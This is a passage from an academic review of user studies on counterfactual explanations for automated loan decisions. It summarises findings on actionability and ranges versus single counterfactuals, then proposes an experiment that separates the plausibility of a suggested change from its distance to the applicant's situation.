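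People may like being asked for their preferences even if their answers make no difference. Budde and colleagues report that *Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions* (Uth, Valera and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more satisfied when they could express their preferences, but did not consistently react better when the suggestions followed those preferences. Budde and colleagues warn that having a say can by itself make a process seem fairer. A lender could therefore raise satisfaction by collecting preferences and ignoring them. To test whether asking improves the advice, researchers should collect preferences from all participants, use them for a random half, and compare how many suggestions people in each half could carry out.

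### Showing a range and checking whether people can use it

Designers also have to decide how to present a suggestion. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 252 people to one of six kinds of explanation for refused loans. Half saw a single altered case, and the others saw a range for each feature, as some participants did in Röber and colleagues' house-price study. The explanations appeared as a table of numbers, text or a diagram.

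Participants answered 12 questions about which change would help, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single cases, and were also more confident and more satisfied. Whether people saw diagrams or text had no reliable effect on understanding, but those who saw diagrams finished in about six minutes, compared with about eight for those who read text.

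This advantage for ranges is much larger than the one Röber and colleagues found, probably because the explanation stayed on the screen, so participants could often check whether the new application fell inside the ranges. In their study, ranges did not help people predict the AI's output once the explanation was gone. The results suggest that ranges are a good way to tell applicants which changes are safe, but not that they teach people how the model works.

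The group that saw single cases may have done little better than chance. Guessing would score about 4.3 if participants had an even chance on each prediction and chose among all four features in the questions about sensitivity. Of the 125 people in this group, 45 said they assumed that an application close to the altered case would probably succeed. That assumption is risky with a closest counterfactual, which lies on the threshold. Our applicant would get the loan with a debt of 15,000 but not with a debt of 15,500.

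To find out whether people think they can act on an explanation, researchers can use the questionnaire that Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, developed from similar tools in fields such as patient education and cybersecurity. It asks whether the information:

1. is clear and easy to understand
2. helps the person understand the reasons for the decision
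3. is relevant to the person's circumstances
4. is socially appropriate
5. lets the person find and correct misunderstandings about their situation
6. lets the person identify at least one feasible action
7. lets the person break an action down into steps

The researchers tested the questionnaire with explanations about loans and about employees who might resign. In one study, 82 people compared pairs of explanations, and in the other, 83 different people rated explanations with the questionnaire. The two methods gave consistent results about which types were more actionable. People found explanations that recommended specific steps the most actionable. For our applicant, "ask the dealer to cancel the car loan in exchange for the car" should therefore seem more actionable than "owe nothing".

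A designer should look at the answers separately as well as together, because only the last two questions are about actions, and a clear and polite explanation could get a good average score without suggesting anything feasible. The fifth question is more relevant to contesting a decision. The participants were judging imaginary situations and could not act, so all the answers measure what people think they can do.

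### An experiment that separates realism from distance

These tools could help with the still-missing experiment that varies data plausibility and distance independently. This is difficult to do. If our applicant's income rises by a and the debt falls by b, the model approves the loan when a + b is at least 5,000. The total change is also a + b, so any larger change takes the applicant past the threshold unless it includes something unhelpful, such as extra debt. Participants shown larger changes would therefore get less precise information about the threshold or see changes that did not contribute to approval.

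One solution is to show every group the same altered case and vary the applicant's original debt. In all four groups below, the applicant earns 40,000 and is told "if you had owed 15,000, you would have got the loan". A chart beside the explanation shows the debts of 40 past applicants with the same income, but not the lender's decisions. In groups where the chart shows few applicants owing about 15,000, it shows more owing about 5,000, and the rest of the chart stays the same.

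| Group | Applicant's debt | Change suggested | Past applicants who owe about 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and typical | 20,000 | 5,000 | 10 of 40 |
| Near and rare | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2 of 40 |
| Far and typical | 30,000 | 15,000 | 10 of 40 |
| Far and rare | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2 of 40 |

The suggestion would change one feature and lie exactly on the threshold in every group. The applicant's starting debt should be equally common in all the charts. Each participant would see eight applicants with different incomes, all constructed this way. The records would come from an invented country so that participants relied less on what they already know about debt.

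Actionability must also be the same in every group. The applicant could have savings that exactly cover the repayment, and the participant could spend 10 of 30 tokens to make it, however large the repayment is. Experimenters could use the sixth question in Singh and colleagues' questionnaire to check whether participants found the changes equally feasible.

Participants would rate, in random order, how believable it is that the applicant could have owed 15,000 and how satisfied they are with the explanation. They would then decide whether to spend the tokens on the change. Approval would earn them 20 tokens, which they could exchange for money, but they would have to judge whether to trust the explanation. Finally, they would predict the model's decisions for 16 new applicants without explanations or charts.

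The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| People judge plausibility by similarity to the facts | Near suggestions are more believable, whatever the chart shows |
| People judge plausibility by what is usual | Typical suggestions are more believable at both distances |
| Satisfaction depends on plausibility | Satisfaction differs between groups in the same way as believability |
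| Minimal changes help people learn because they are believable | Groups that find the suggestions more believable predict better |
| Minimal changes help people learn because they are informative | All four groups predict equally well |
| Effort makes people unwilling to make large changes | All four groups are equally willing to spend the tokens |
| Size itself makes people unwilling to make large changes | Fewer people spend the tokens in the far groups |

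Tominaga and colleagues found that people were most willing to act on the smallest changes and about equally willing to act on all the others. The smallest changes probably also required the least effort, so the last two rows would help to interpret this finding.

Lucas and Kemp's model makes a precise prediction about believability. If the debt is a single loan and s is 0.53, the imagined world contains a debt of about 15,000 with probability 0.47 × 0.25 = 0.12 in the typical groups and 0.47 × 0.05 = 0.02 in the rare ones. The applicant's actual debt does not affect these probabilities. If the debt is made up of separate 5,000 loans, the near suggestion removes one loan and the far suggestion removes three, so distance should matter as well. The researchers should therefore tell participants how many loans the applicant has.

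The experiment would have to be much larger than the Alien Zoo, which compared 74 people. It would need about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the near and far groups. It would need about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting that typicality matters 0.3 standard deviations more for far suggestions than for near ones. Researchers who want to conclude that a difference is too small to matter should decide in advance how small that is.

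A fifth group could test the kind of suggestion that density-guided methods produce. Its members would see the applicant who owes 20,000 and the chart in which a debt of 15,000 is rare, but the explanation would suggest owing 5,000, which is common in that chart. Like the suggestion in the far and typical group, this one is typical and 15,000 away from the facts, but it lies well past the threshold. If the fifth group predicted worse than the far and typical group, the likely reason would be that its explanations did not show where the threshold was. A designer could then keep typical suggestions for people who want advice and state the threshold separately.
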